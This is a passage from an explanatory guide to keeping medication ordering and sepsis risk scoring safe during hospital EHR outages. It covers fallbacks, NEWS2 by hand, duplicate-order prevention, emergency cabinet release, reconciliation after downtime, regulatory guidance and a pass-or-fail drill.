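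The screen should also show that the service has failed. Otherwise, a charge nurse may take an empty list of high-risk patients to mean there are none and move a nurse to another ward. *Evidence-based usability design principles for medication alerting systems* recommends telling users when necessary data are missing, and ONC suggests a notice on the login page or in the EHR when a clinical connection isn't working. A failed model cannot report its own failure, so the EHR should run a timer and display the notice if it receives nothing from the model before the timer runs out.

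A hospital can tell a broken feed from a night with no alerts by sending data for an invented test patient every five minutes. Because the data never change, the score should stay the same. If no score comes back, something in the chain has failed, and if the score is different, somebody has changed the model or the way it reads the data. The hospital can also occasionally send data for a high-risk test patient to check that a page reaches a test device. ONC describes a similar method for measuring a slow EHR, in which a program enters a test order at midnight and requests it every minute for 24 hours. An hourly average response time above five seconds counts as downtime.

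### A fallback may call for help but not order

The hospital should not let a simple rule start antibiotics while the model is down, even though physicians are busier and everything takes longer. Automatic treatment would be least safe during an outage. If a patient's chart won't open, nobody can see that he once had anaphylaxis after penicillin, and an automatic order for penicillin could kill him.

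A fallback may notify people, but it never gains authority to order medication. Its software account needs the same limits as the model's. A technician creating an emergency account at night can easily break this rule by granting full rights to save time. A nurse can still use a standing order or an emergency protocol that the hospital approved beforehand, because a person has assessed the patient.

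### Orders caught in the outage

A draft prompted by a risk score normally expires an hour after the score. When the feed fails, the EHR may not receive the allergy entry or kidney result that would have cancelled the draft sooner, so it should lock these drafts as soon as it detects the failure. Physicians can still write their own orders. The expiry also has to be set as a time of day, not a countdown. If a server stops with 20 minutes left on a countdown, the draft could still have 20 minutes left when the server restarts five hours later.

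A laptop that loses its wireless connection may save an order and send it when the connection returns. By then the physician may have written the order on paper and the nurse may have given the dose. When the laptop reconnects, nothing it saved should become an order until a prescriber has reviewed the patient's current record. The fresh login at signing helps because a disconnected laptop can't confirm with the EHR that the physician is authorized to prescribe, so anything it saved is still a draft.

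AHRQ PSNet describes how a waiting order can cause a second dose even without an outage. A patient with a skin infection received the antibiotic vancomycin, ordered for every 12 hours, in the emergency department. About three hours later he moved to a ward, where a nurse found vancomycin among the admission orders and gave it again. She couldn't see the first dose because the two departments' systems were not linked.

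Signed orders need a different safeguard. Suppose the EHR sends an order to the pharmacy, the pharmacy system stores it, and the network drops the confirmation. The EHR can't tell whether the order or the confirmation was lost, so it sends the order again. To keep this from creating two orders, the systems should work as follows:

1. The EHR gives the order a unique identifier when the physician signs it.
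2. Every attempt to send the order uses that same identifier.
3. The pharmacy system looks for the identifier before it creates anything.
4. If it finds a match, it creates no new order and sends the confirmation again.

FHIR has a function for the third and fourth steps. Oracle's *Conditional Create* explains that the sender attaches a search to the new record, and the server creates the record only if the search finds nothing. But HL7 members agreed early in FHIR's development that not every server would support such operations, so the hospital has to ask its pharmacy vendor whether its server does. If the same identifier arrives with a different dose, the pharmacy system should stop and alert a pharmacist.

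An identifier does not prevent duplicates when two people order the same drug, because each order has its own identifier. Wetterneck, Walker and Blosky (2011), in *Factors contributing to an increase in duplicate medication order errors*, found that duplicate orders rose sharply after two intensive care units adopted electronic ordering. Duplicate-drug warnings and the pharmacist's review are still necessary.

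Orders can also disappear. At a US veterans' hospital in Spokane, Washington, a new EHR failed to deliver more than 11,000 orders between October 2020 and June 2021, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (2022). Clinicians had picked menu locations that the software could not match to a real destination. The EHR accepted their signatures, showed the orders as complete and sent them to a queue nobody at the hospital knew about. Reviewers found 149 cases of harm, two of them major. About 77% of the orders were for radiology and the cause was not a network fault, but a lost antibiotic order would also look complete to the physician who signed it. The EHR should therefore show "not received by pharmacy" beside a signed order until confirmation arrives.

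### Choosing what takes over

A hospital can prepare several fallbacks, each of which covers different failures.

| Fallback | Still works without | Fails with | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second server | The main server | The data feed, the EHR or a shared connection | A faulty update can break both |
| Model on site | The cloud and the internet | The data feed, the EHR or the local network | The hospital has to maintain and test it |
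| Simple rule in the EHR | The vendor's model | The EHR or the vital signs it needs | It flags different patients |
| Bedside score | Any computer | Too few nurses to take measurements | Staff have to know when to start |

A second server is the easiest backup to buy, but it often helps less than expected. Suppose the main server is unavailable 1% of the time, or 88 hours a year, and the hospital's only internet cable is down 0.5% of the time, or 44 hours. Together, these outages leave the hospital without a score for about 131 hours a year. A second server that fails independently cuts this to 45 hours, nearly all from the cable. A third would save less than one more hour, so a second internet connection would be a better use of the money. ONC recommends two cables in separate trenches, or a wireless link from a different provider.

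A model that runs on site does not depend on the hospital's internet connection. A score based on vital signs and laboratory results needs little computing power, so an ordinary hospital server can usually run it if the vendor's licence allows. Keeping the local copy the same as the one in the cloud is harder. If the vendor updates only the cloud version, the old threshold may flag a very different number of patients when the local copy takes over. The hospital can run both copies on the same data every day, without showing clinicians the local scores, and investigate when the two differ.

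A simple rule inside the EHR needs no vendor. The alert in the SCREEN trial was a rule of this kind, and few commercial models have comparable evidence, so such a rule may be a reasonable substitute. It still needs its own silent run to show how many alerts to expect when it is switched on.

### NEWS2 by hand

The Royal College of Physicians, the UK professional body that publishes NEWS2, deliberately built the score from measurements nurses already took. The points below follow the College's *The NEWS scoring system* and use invented readings for the man with a fever.

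| Measurement | His reading | Points |
|---|---:|---:|
| Breaths per minute | 22 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 95% | 1 |
| Extra oxygen | None | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 88 mmHg | 3 |
| Pulse per minute | 108 | 1 |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.4 °C | 1 |
| **Total** | | **8** |

The Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) calls for an urgent or emergency response to a total score of 7 or more, from a team that includes staff with critical care skills. A total of 5 or 6 requires an urgent response, as does a 3 in any single measurement, though ward staff can handle a single 3. The college used to treat a single 3 the same as a total of 5, but changed this after an analysis found that escalating care for every 3 in one measurement would add 40% to the workload and detect only 3% more bad outcomes. The fallback card should still include an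 instruction for nurses to call for help at once if a patient with suspected sepsis has a systolic pressure of 90 or below.

Some patients need a different chart because NEWS2 is not for children under 16 or pregnant women, and it is unpredictable in people with high spinal cord injuries. NEWS2 has a separate oxygen scale for patients whose lung disease causes carbon dioxide to build up in the blood.

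What a hospital loses by falling back to NEWS2 depends on which model it normally uses. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores in 362,926 admissions at seven hospital campuses of Yale New Haven Health. In 16,693 of them, the patient moved from a ward to intensive care or died on the ward. The table gives the results for NEWS2 and two machine-learning scores, eCART and Epic's Deterioration Index, at their high-risk thresholds.

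| | eCART | NEWS2 | Epic Deterioration Index |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AUROC | 0.895 | 0.831 | 0.808 |
| Admissions flagged | 46,682 | 50,512 | 37,996 |
| Deteriorating patients found | 76.1% | 65.4% | 53.7% |
| Median warning time | 11 hours | 6 hours | 1 hour |

A hospital that relied on eCART would detect about 11 percentage points fewer of its deteriorating patients with NEWS2. One that relied on the Epic index might detect more, but with more alerts. The study measured general deterioration, not sepsis, and the researchers' affiliations include AgileMD, which sells eCART. NEWS2 will probably perform worse on paper than the table suggests, because nurses will calculate it every few hours, whereas the study used a computer that recalculated it whenever new data arrived.

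The loss is still small if outages are short. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 admissions a year and 4.6% of those patients deteriorate, the same rate as at Yale. If it normally uses eCART but switches to NEWS2 during 45 hours of outages a year, it would miss about one extra patient every four years. If nobody noticed the outages and nothing replaced the score, nearly two patients a year would go without an alert they should have had, though staff would recognise some of them anyway. Telling staff promptly that the score is unavailable therefore matters more than which fallback the hospital chooses.

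When the nurse works by hand, she loses the laboratory results, the trend over several hours and the automatic page. She can still take the measurements that show shock, and doing so brings her to the bedside. The physician still needs to examine the patient.

### Five states, from normal to recovery

Staff can't work out these rules in the middle of an outage, so the hospital should define them in advance as a small number of states. The following design is hypothetical, and its time limits are starting points to test in drills.

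| State | Trigger | Display | Permitted actions | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Test messages arrive every 5 minutes | Score and time of data | Software notifies staff and prepares drafts; prescribers sign | Drafts expire 1 hour after the score |
| Delayed data | No test message for 15 minutes | Last score in grey, with its data time | No new suggestions; EHR locks existing score-prompted drafts; prescribers write their own orders | Becomes "no score" after 30 minutes |
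| No score | Delayed data for 30 minutes, or no answer from the model for 15 | No number; a banner tells staff to use NEWS2 | A simple rule may notify; prescribers write their own orders | NEWS2 for every patient within 1 hour, then hourly if infection is suspected |
| No EHR | Charts won't open for 5 minutes, or at once in an emergency | Telephone announcement; read-only copy with its refresh time | NEWS2 by hand; prescribers sign paper orders | Decide on the backup EHR before 2 hours |
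| Recovery | The EHR is back | A banner says that delayed orders are on hold | Staff enter doses and vital signs; prescribers review held orders; scores stay hidden | Ends when records are complete and test messages have worked for 30 minutes |

The two-hour limit comes from ONC, which advises hospitals to activate their backup site before an unplanned outage has lasted that long. The announcement is made by telephone because email and internet telephones may depend on the failed network.

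In this invented night, the man with a fever passes through all five states.

| Time | State | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 00:10 | Normal | The last vital signs reach the model, which calculates a score of 0.38. |
| 00:25 | Delayed data | Three test messages have failed to arrive. The score turns grey. |
| 00:55 | No score | The number disappears and the banner tells staff to use NEWS2. |
| 01:20 | No score | His nurse works out a NEWS2 of 4. He has a fever, so she plans to repeat it within the hour. |
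| 02:15 | No score | His NEWS2 is 8. She telephones the physician and the response nurse. |
| 02:28 | No score | The physician has examined him. She writes and signs an order for piperacillin-tazobactam every eight hours. The EHR shows "not received by pharmacy". |
| 02:30 | No EHR | The ward's network fails. She writes the order on paper and notes that it replaces the electronic one. |
| 02:45 | No EHR | The nurse gives the first dose and records it on paper. |
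| 05:10 | Recovery | The network returns. The 02:28 order reaches the pharmacy, which holds it because it is more than 15 minutes old. |
| 05:25 | Recovery | The physician sees the paper record, cancels the held order and enters a new one with a first dose at 02:45. |
| 06:30 | Normal | Staff have entered the missing vital signs and doses, and the scores reappear. |

Without these rules, the screen would have shown 0.38 all night. The electronic order would have reached the pharmacy at 05:10 as an ordinary active order, and the man might have received his second dose less than three hours after the first. Recording the true time of the first dose keeps later doses on schedule. Western Health's *Downtime EMR Post Downtime Medication Reconciliation Medical Officers* (2023), from an Australian hospital group, gives doctors the same instruction for drugs they start during an outage.

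### An offline copy of the order sets

When the EHR fails, physicians also lose the order sets that remind them which tests and drugs to consider. *Development and Evaluation of ORCA, a Resilient Solution for Order Set Access* (Proctor and Desai, *Applied Clinical Informatics*, 2025) describes a website from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia that keeps copies of these order sets. ORCA (Offsite Repository for Clinical Assets) runs outside the hospital's own systems and looks much like the EHR. The researchers built it partly because paper protocols are hard to keep up to date.

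Sixteen clinicians from different specialties carried out set tasks with ORCA while thinking aloud. They gave it a mean score of 86.2 out of 100 on UMUX, a short usability questionnaire. They liked the familiar layout and the access from outside, but they also identified critical gaps in dynamic decision support, which responds to the individual patient. About 25% of the coded responses concerned system limitations, and 23% concerned fitting ORCA into the hospital's work.

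A static copy can list the usual antibiotic and dose, but without the patient's record it can't warn of an allergy or kidney failure. The physician and pharmacist have to check for both themselves, and a high usability score might make that easier to forget. The study did not test ORCA in a real outage or count prescribing errors, so it shows that clinicians can navigate the tool but doesn't show that patients are safer. A website that only displays order sets has one advantage over a more capable system in keeping suggestions separate from orders, because it has no connection through which it could place an order.

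### Small hospitals with poor connections

A rural hospital may have one internet cable, one physician at night and nobody on site who can restart a server. For small clinics, ONC suggests a mobile internet connection that can run a cloud-based EHR if the cable fails. A small hospital can do the same, but it should check whether the mobile mast depends on the same cable or power line as the hospital. If it does, a satellite link may be the only independent route. The router and network switches also need emergency power, or the backup connection will fail in a power cut.

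A slow backup link can carry the essential data if the hospital decides in advance what to send first. Orders, allergies, vital signs and laboratory results are mostly short text, while a single scan can fill the link for minutes. Delaying scans may keep both the EHR and the score working.

If the connection drops for a minute or two many times a day and the banner appears each time, staff will soon ignore it. The hypothetical design therefore waits 15 minutes before it declares a delay and requires 30 minutes of working test messages before it returns to normal. Slow connections also cause errors. ONC warns that when a screen takes too long to load, a computer may store the user's keystrokes and enter them in the wrong field once the form appears. Staff should therefore treat an EHR this slow as if it had failed.

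If the hospital loses access to the cloud every week, it should consider making NEWS2 its normal tool and using the model as an addition. Nurses would then already be using the fallback when the connection fails.

### Testing by cutting the links

The only convincing test of a fallback is to disable the system it replaces. The hospital can start in a test copy of the EHR with invented patients, then repeat the tests on one live ward at a quiet time, with extra staff and someone ready to reconnect the link.

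| What the team cuts | What should happen |
|---|---|
| The vital signs feed, with the model still running | The score turns grey within 15 minutes, even though the model keeps recalculating |
| The model service | The banner appears, and the simple rule notifies a nurse |
| The main internet cable | The second connection takes over without duplicate alerts |
| The paging system | The escalation ladder switches to an ordinary telephone |
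| The pharmacy's confirmation, after it has stored the order | The EHR sends again, and the pharmacy still has one order |
| A laptop with an unsigned draft, for more than an hour | The draft has expired when the laptop reconnects |

Stopping a single feed is the test most likely to expose a bad design, because it may not set off any alarms. Technicians often test by shutting down a whole server, which sets off every alarm.

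ONC recommends testing the backup computer system at least quarterly, checking the read-only copy weekly if possible, and holding an unannounced downtime drill at least once a year. The hospital should also repeat the relevant cuts after each software release, since *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists releases among the causes of faulty alerts. An unannounced drill tests whether staff notice the banner and know where the NEWS2 charts are, but it should never remove access to a real patient's allergies.

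Reconnecting is also risky. ONC warns that restarting a connection incorrectly can lose or corrupt data in transit without alerting users. The team can empty the queues first in a planned test but not after a real failure, when it should instead compare the orders the EHR sent with those the pharmacy received. If the EHR sent 412 orders and the pharmacy received 409, someone has to find the other three before the ward returns to normal.

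The count has to come from the systems themselves. In June 2022, the executive in charge of the veterans' EHR programme told inspectors that the unknown queue held 28 orders on average. The VA Office of Inspector General had checked it that morning and found 522.

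## Ordering drugs during an outage and returning to normal

Outages are common, though most affect only part of a hospital. *Electronic Health Record Downtime Events of a Hospital* (2025) counted 204 in the adverse event reports of one Chinese hospital between January 2018 and August 2022, or nearly four a month. All but eight were unplanned, and about three-quarters affected only certain departments. Medication was the most frequent category, with 52 events. The study classed 76% of the 204 as disruptions to patient care. The share among all outages is probably lower, because staff are unlikely to file an adverse event report about an outage that bothered nobody.

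Only 76 of the 80,381 safety reports in a US database explicitly described a problem during EHR downtime, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *5 study insights into patient safety events when EHRs go down*. Nearly half of these involved laboratory orders and results, and about 14.5% involved drugs. The total is almost certainly too low, because staff working on paper have little time to file reports, and a report about a wrong dose may not mention that the computers were down.

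### Large outages and deaths

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed Windows computers around the world. The American Hospital Association's *CrowdStrike technology outage causing global disruption across industries including impacts hospitals* (2024) reported that day that some hospitals had noticed almost nothing, while others had delayed or cancelled procedures or diverted patients. Researchers later estimated that the outage interrupted digital services at at least 759 US hospitals. More than a fifth of the interruptions they observed involved patient-facing services, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates*. The researchers probed the hospitals' internet-connected systems from outside at regular intervals, which can show that a service stopped responding but not why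 it stopped or whether any patient was harmed.

The best evidence on deaths concerns ransomware, software that locks a hospital's systems until someone pays. *Hacked to Pieces* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) linked attacks to Medicare claims. Its abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), reports that the number of patients fell by 17 to 24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks. It also reports that deaths rose by 34 to 38% among patients already in hospital when the attack began. SecureWorld (2024), covering an earlier version of the research, reported a rise from about three deaths per 100 patients to four.

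Neprash and colleagues focused on patients already in hospital when an attack began, because attacked hospitals turn ambulances away and the patients who arrive during an attack may differ from the usual ones. They used hospitals that were attacked at least five weeks later as the comparison group, which makes it less likely that the attacked hospitals were simply worse to begin with. An earlier draft, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay's *Hacked to Pieces*, covered 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021 and found the largest effects in the most severe attacks and among Black patients. Ransomware can also disable scanners, laboratories and telephones, so the extra deaths are not an estimate of the effect of losing only the ordering software or a sepsis score.

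Attacks have continued since then. The National's *How are hospitals preparing for increased cyber attacks and power cuts* (2026) cites a count of more than 65 that disrupted patient care between January 2022 and September 2026. One hit the University of Mississippi Medical Center (UMMC) on 19 February 2026. Associated Press' *Mississippi hospital system closes all clinics after ransomware attack* (2026) reported that the hospitals and emergency rooms stayed open. Staff lost the EHR and had limited access to telephones and email, and the clinics did not resume normal work until 2 March, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). Eight days into the attack, the head of UMMC (2026) wrote to staff that the change to paper had been effective and care had remained safe, but she gave no figures. She also described a steep learning curve for clinicians who had never used paper charts.

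Outages also happen without a cyberattack. A network failure at Mass General Brigham in 2026 forced more than 12 hospitals to use paper from about noon until the evening, according to WHDH's *Mass General Brigham dealing with network outage* (2026). The National reported that a Microsoft failure in November left hundreds of British hospitals and GP surgeries unable to confirm appointments or open patient information. A hospital therefore needs a paper procedure that works whether an outage lasts an afternoon or more than a week.

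### From declaring downtime to giving the dose

The following procedure starts when the EHR is unavailable on a ward. It combines ONC advice with ordinary nursing and pharmacy practice, and no trial has tested it as a whole.

| Step | Electronic safeguard that is gone | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Declare downtime | One shared, current record | A named person announces the start time by telephone; paper is now the official record |
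| 2. Open read-only records | Live allergies, drugs and results | The latest backup copy, printed for each patient with its refresh time |
| 3. Switch to paper orders | Required fields and dose limits | A printed form with a space for every required item |
| 4. Identify the patient and sign | Login and check of prescribing rights | Two identifiers on every page; printed name, signature and time; a list of prescribers in the pharmacy |
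| 5. Check allergies and interactions | Automatic warnings | Questions to the patient or family; a pharmacist with an offline drug reference |
| 6. Release the drug | Link between the cabinet and approved orders | A pharmacist approves the paper order; emergency release for urgent doses only |
| 7. Give and record the dose | Barcode scan and list of doses due | Identifiers read aloud; a second nurse for high-risk drugs; one administration sheet per patient |
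| 8. Screen for sepsis | Risk score and automatic page | NEWS2 by hand at fixed times, and a telephone call |

Without a clear start time, some nurses will write on paper while others keep trying the EHR, and the ward will have two incomplete records. ONC wants the policy to name who is in charge on the clinical and technical sides and to state how often they will update staff.

The read-only copy may need a different login from the usual one, so the ward should keep the login details where staff can get them without a computer. If the last hourly copy was made at 13:00 and the EHR fails at 13:55, the copy will not show an antibiotic that a nurse gave at 13:40. Staff should therefore start each paper administration sheet with the doses given since the copy was made, while the nurses who gave them are still on the ward.

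Suggestions and orders also have to stay separate on paper. If a hospital prints its sepsis screening chart and an antibiotic order on the same sheet, with the drug already ticked, it repeats the preselection it should have removed from its software. The chart and the order form should be separate documents, and the pharmacy should refuse any unsigned order. New patients need temporary record numbers, which ONC says the hospital must later match to their permanent ones.

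To check for allergies, the physician asks what happened when the patient took the drug, because "allergic to penicillin" may mean a stomach ache or anaphylaxis. The physician then compares the answer with the printed copy. To check for interactions and duplicates, the pharmacist keeps a paper list of each patient's current drugs and compares every new order with it. If the patient is confused and the copy is unavailable, the only way to get this information may be to call a relative or the patient's usual pharmacy.

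Step 8 takes more nursing time than it appears to. Suppose a ward has 30 patients and five nurses on a 12-hour shift. Six patients with suspected infection need a NEWS2 score every hour, and the other 24 need one every four hours. If taking the measurements and calculating the score takes five minutes, the shift's 144 scores take 12 hours, a fifth of the total nursing time. Nurses would have taken some of these measurements anyway, but a hospital that plans for long outages should also plan for extra staff. Fixed times matter because no software will remind nurses that a score is overdue.

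Laboratory results also need a fixed reporting procedure. The laboratory should phone the patient's nurse to report a raised lactate or a positive blood culture. The nurse should read the result back, write it down and tell the physician.

### Emergency cabinet release

A profiled dispensing cabinet that has lost its connection to the pharmacy receives no new orders. It can usually still release drugs that a pharmacist approved before the failure, but an antibiotic ordered on paper will not appear under the patient's name. The pharmacy can then put the cabinet into emergency release, which some manufacturers call critical override. This extends override, the removal of a drug without a pharmacist's review, to almost every stocked drug.

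The best-known death after a cabinet override happened at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in December 2017. A nurse looking for Versed, a sedative, typed "VE" into a cabinet, used the override and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles. Nobody scanned the drug before she gave it, and the patient died. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices now recommends that cabinets require at least five letters of a drug's name for an override search.

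An outage also increases the risk of giving a double dose, as in the Pennsylvania piperacillin-tazobactam case, and of dispensing drugs from old orders. If a physician stops a drug on paper at 15:00, the cabinet may still list it as approved at 17:00 and release it without an override.

Emergency release removes the pharmacist's check, but the nurse still needs a signed order or a valid standing order. The following limits keep some of the protection:

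- The pharmacy chooses in advance which drugs the cabinet may release this way, and leaves out paralysing drugs except where staff need them for emergencies.
- A second person compares the package with the signed paper order before the drug leaves the cabinet area.
- The nurse writes the patient, drug, dose and time on a removal log, even if the cabinet keeps its own.
- A pharmacist goes to the ward to review orders there, starting with those for drugs that staff have already removed.
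- One named pharmacist switches emergency release off when the connection returns and no urgent order is waiting.

If the outage lasts more than an hour or two, moving a pharmacist to the ward is probably the most useful of these measures, because it restores the missing review without needing a runner to carry every form to the pharmacy.

### Why the return of the EHR is dangerous

When the EHR comes back, its records stop at the start of the outage. The screen looks normal and staff are keen to stop using paper, but the doses from the past few hours are recorded only in a binder. In a hypothetical case, a hospital turns everything back on at once while a 68-year-old woman is being treated with gentamicin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys and inner ear and that physicians often give only once a day.

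| Time | What happens | What the EHR contains |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The EHR fails. | No antibiotic |
| 15:10 | Her NEWS2 is 7, and the nurse calls the physician. | No change |
| 15:30 | The physician suspects a urinary infection and signs a paper order for one 350 mg dose. | No change |
| 15:50 | The nurse gives the dose and records it on paper. | No change |
| 19:00 | The EHR returns as the shifts change. | Still no antibiotic |
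| 19:10 | Staff enter the afternoon's vital signs. The risk score rises to 0.78, above the threshold of 0.60. | High score, no antibiotic |
| 19:12 | The software pages the night physician and suggests 350 mg of gentamicin. | Proposal |
| 19:25 | She examines the patient, who still has a fever, finds no antibiotic in the chart and signs. | Active order |
| 19:45 | A nurse scans the drug and gives it. | One dose, though the patient has had two |

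The patient received two daily doses in under four hours. The night physician examined the patient, made her own decision and signed with a fresh login. The software would have withheld the alert if its data had included the first dose. The duplicate warning and the pharmacist missed the repeat because the earlier order wasn't in the record, and the barcode matched. The checks agreed but did not prevent the error because they all used the same incomplete record.

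A clerk could also make the opposite mistake by entering the paper order at 19:05 without recording the dose already given. The EHR may then treat the order as new and show the first dose as due now. This can lead to the same double dose even when no risk score is involved.

### Reconciliation in an order that prevents a double dose

Reconciliation compares the paper and electronic records so that every order and dose appears once. Until it is finished for a patient, the paper sheet should remain that patient's official drug record, and the EHR should show a warning that says so. Staff then work through these steps:

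1. **Hold everything automatic.** Suggestions, sepsis alerts and delayed orders stay on hold, and nurses give any dose that is due from the paper sheet.
2. **Confirm who the patient is.** Staff match temporary record numbers to permanent ones before they enter anything else, or the doses may go into the wrong chart.
3. **Enter new allergies and reactions.** The drug checks can then use them in the later steps.
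4. **Enter each paper order together with its doses.** The order stays on hold, with its original prescriber and start time, until someone has recorded every dose at the time the patient received it.
5. **Compare the doses with the cabinet's removals.** Each removed drug should match a recorded dose, a return or documented waste. A missing match may be a dose that nobody wrote down.
6. **Have a prescriber review the whole list.** The prescriber cancels duplicates, confirms what should continue and sets the next dose from the last one the patient received.
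7. **Have a pharmacist check the result and release the orders.** The EHR then becomes the official drug record again, and staff remove the paper sheet from the bedside.

In the example, step 4 would have put the 15:50 dose into the EHR before any suggestion could appear. Patients should come first if they have a dose due in the next two hours, are about to move to another ward, or take insulin, blood thinners or opioids.

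After a long outage, staff can't realistically enter every paper record into the system. On a ward where 30 patients each receive 10 doses a day, eight days on paper produce 2,400 doses, which would take 40 hours to enter at one minute each. ONC advises entering information such as orders as coded data, which software can read, and scanning any paper records that aren't otherwise entered. A hospital could enter every dose from the last 48 hours and scan the rest. It would also have to enter earlier doses of any drug taken less than once a day, since a weekly dose from five days ago still determines when the next one is due.

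### When to switch the alerts back on

Allergy and duplicate-drug warnings should return with the EHR, because staff need them while they enter the paper orders. Some warnings will be irrelevant because they concern doses the patient has already had. The sepsis score should return last, after its data feed has passed the tests and staff have completed the ward's records.

The charge nurse and the pharmacist can sign off one ward at a time, confirming that every patient has been through all seven steps and that the latest vital signs and laboratory results are in the EHR. The software should then calculate a new score from current data and discard any alert based on the afternoon's measurements. Otherwise, physicians may receive a dozen pages about patients they have already treated.

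A patient can deteriorate while the score is hidden, so nurses continue NEWS2 by hand until the ward has its sign-off. If one patient's records are still incomplete after several hours, the hospital could restore the score for the rest of the ward and keep that patient on paper screening. No study has compared restart times, so the hospital should record any double doses or late treatment during recovery and use them to adjust the rule.

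### What regulators and safety organisations ask for

ONC's contingency guide, one of eight SAFER guides for checking the safety of an EHR, recommends that hospitals keep enough paper forms in each care area for at least eight hours and train staff in paper ordering. It also recommends keeping a printed copy of the downtime policy on every unit and at a safe site elsewhere, reviewing the policy at least every two years, and investigating any unexpected outage that lasts more than 24 hours. Eight hours of forms would have been about enough for the Mass General Brigham failure but not for the attack on UMMC, so a hospital also needs a way to get more forms, either from a printer that works without the network or from an outside supplier.

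The guide is advice, and following it does not establish legal compliance. Medicare's EHR programme requires participating hospitals to attest each year that they have completed the SAFER self-assessment, but they do not have to show that they follow every recommendation.

The Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) legally requires hospitals to have a data backup plan, a disaster recovery plan and a plan for operating in emergency mode (45 CFR 164.308(a)(7)). They must also test and revise these plans and rank their systems by importance, unless they document why that would not be reasonable and adopt a suitable alternative. In January 2025 the government proposed stricter requirements, including written procedures for restoring critical systems within 72 hours, so a hospital should check the current text. The rule protects electronic health information,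 so a hospital could comply with it and still have no safe way to enter doses recorded on paper. ONC says a HIPAA contingency plan covers many but not all of ONC's recommendations.

Medicare's conditions for hospitals also include a general duty to prepare for emergencies. SC Media's *Why ransomware is so dangerous for healthcare* argues that this duty covers cyberattacks, and warns that many paper procedures are suited to outages that last hours, not weeks.

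The US patient safety organisation ECRI ranked unpreparedness for a "digital darkness" event, a sudden loss of electronic systems and patient information, second among its health technology hazards for 2026 (*Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*). ECRI's *When Healthcare Systems Go Dark* recommends that hospitals test their backups by restoring them, define roles for clinical and technical leaders, and find out how long each vendor expects recovery to take. It also recommends including long outages and partial failures in drills. This advice fills a gap in many drills, which end when the computers come back. None of these documents has a rule for restarting a sepsis score, so each hospital has to write its own.

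### A drill with pass-or-fail criteria

The drill below uses a training copy of the EHR, dummy drug packs and two simulated patients, so no real patient loses access to treatment. The first patient has sepsis and a severe penicillin allergy that appears only in the read-only copy. The second is the woman whose gentamicin is recorded on paper. The outage lasts two hours, then a new group of staff takes over and the EHR returns. The staff must change because the nurse who gave the gentamicin would remember it.

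| What observers check | Standard for a pass |
|---|---|
| Declaration | Someone declares downtime by telephone within 10 minutes and gives a start time |
| Read-only record | A nurse finds the penicillin allergy within 5 minutes of opening it |
| Paper orders | Every order has all the required items and a signature before anyone removes the drug |
| Sepsis care | Every NEWS2 is on time, and the first patient gets a suitable antibiotic within 60 minutes of a score of 7 |
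| Cabinet | Every removed pack matches an order and a dose, return or waste record |
| Re-entry | Every dose appears in the EHR once, at the time staff gave it |
| Restart | No sepsis alert appears before the charge nurse and pharmacist sign off the ward |

A ward fails the drill if it makes any of three errors: a penicillin for the first patient, a second dose of gentamicin for the other, or any drug given without a signed order or valid standing order. The time limits are starting points, and a ward that misses one by a few minutes may only need a better form. A ward that makes any of the three errors should correct the cause and repeat the drill within a month, preferably at night.

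One successful drill is weak evidence that the procedure works. If staff handle 20 simulated doses without a mistake, their true error rate could still be as high as 14%, so the hospital should combine results across wards and shifts before drawing a conclusion.
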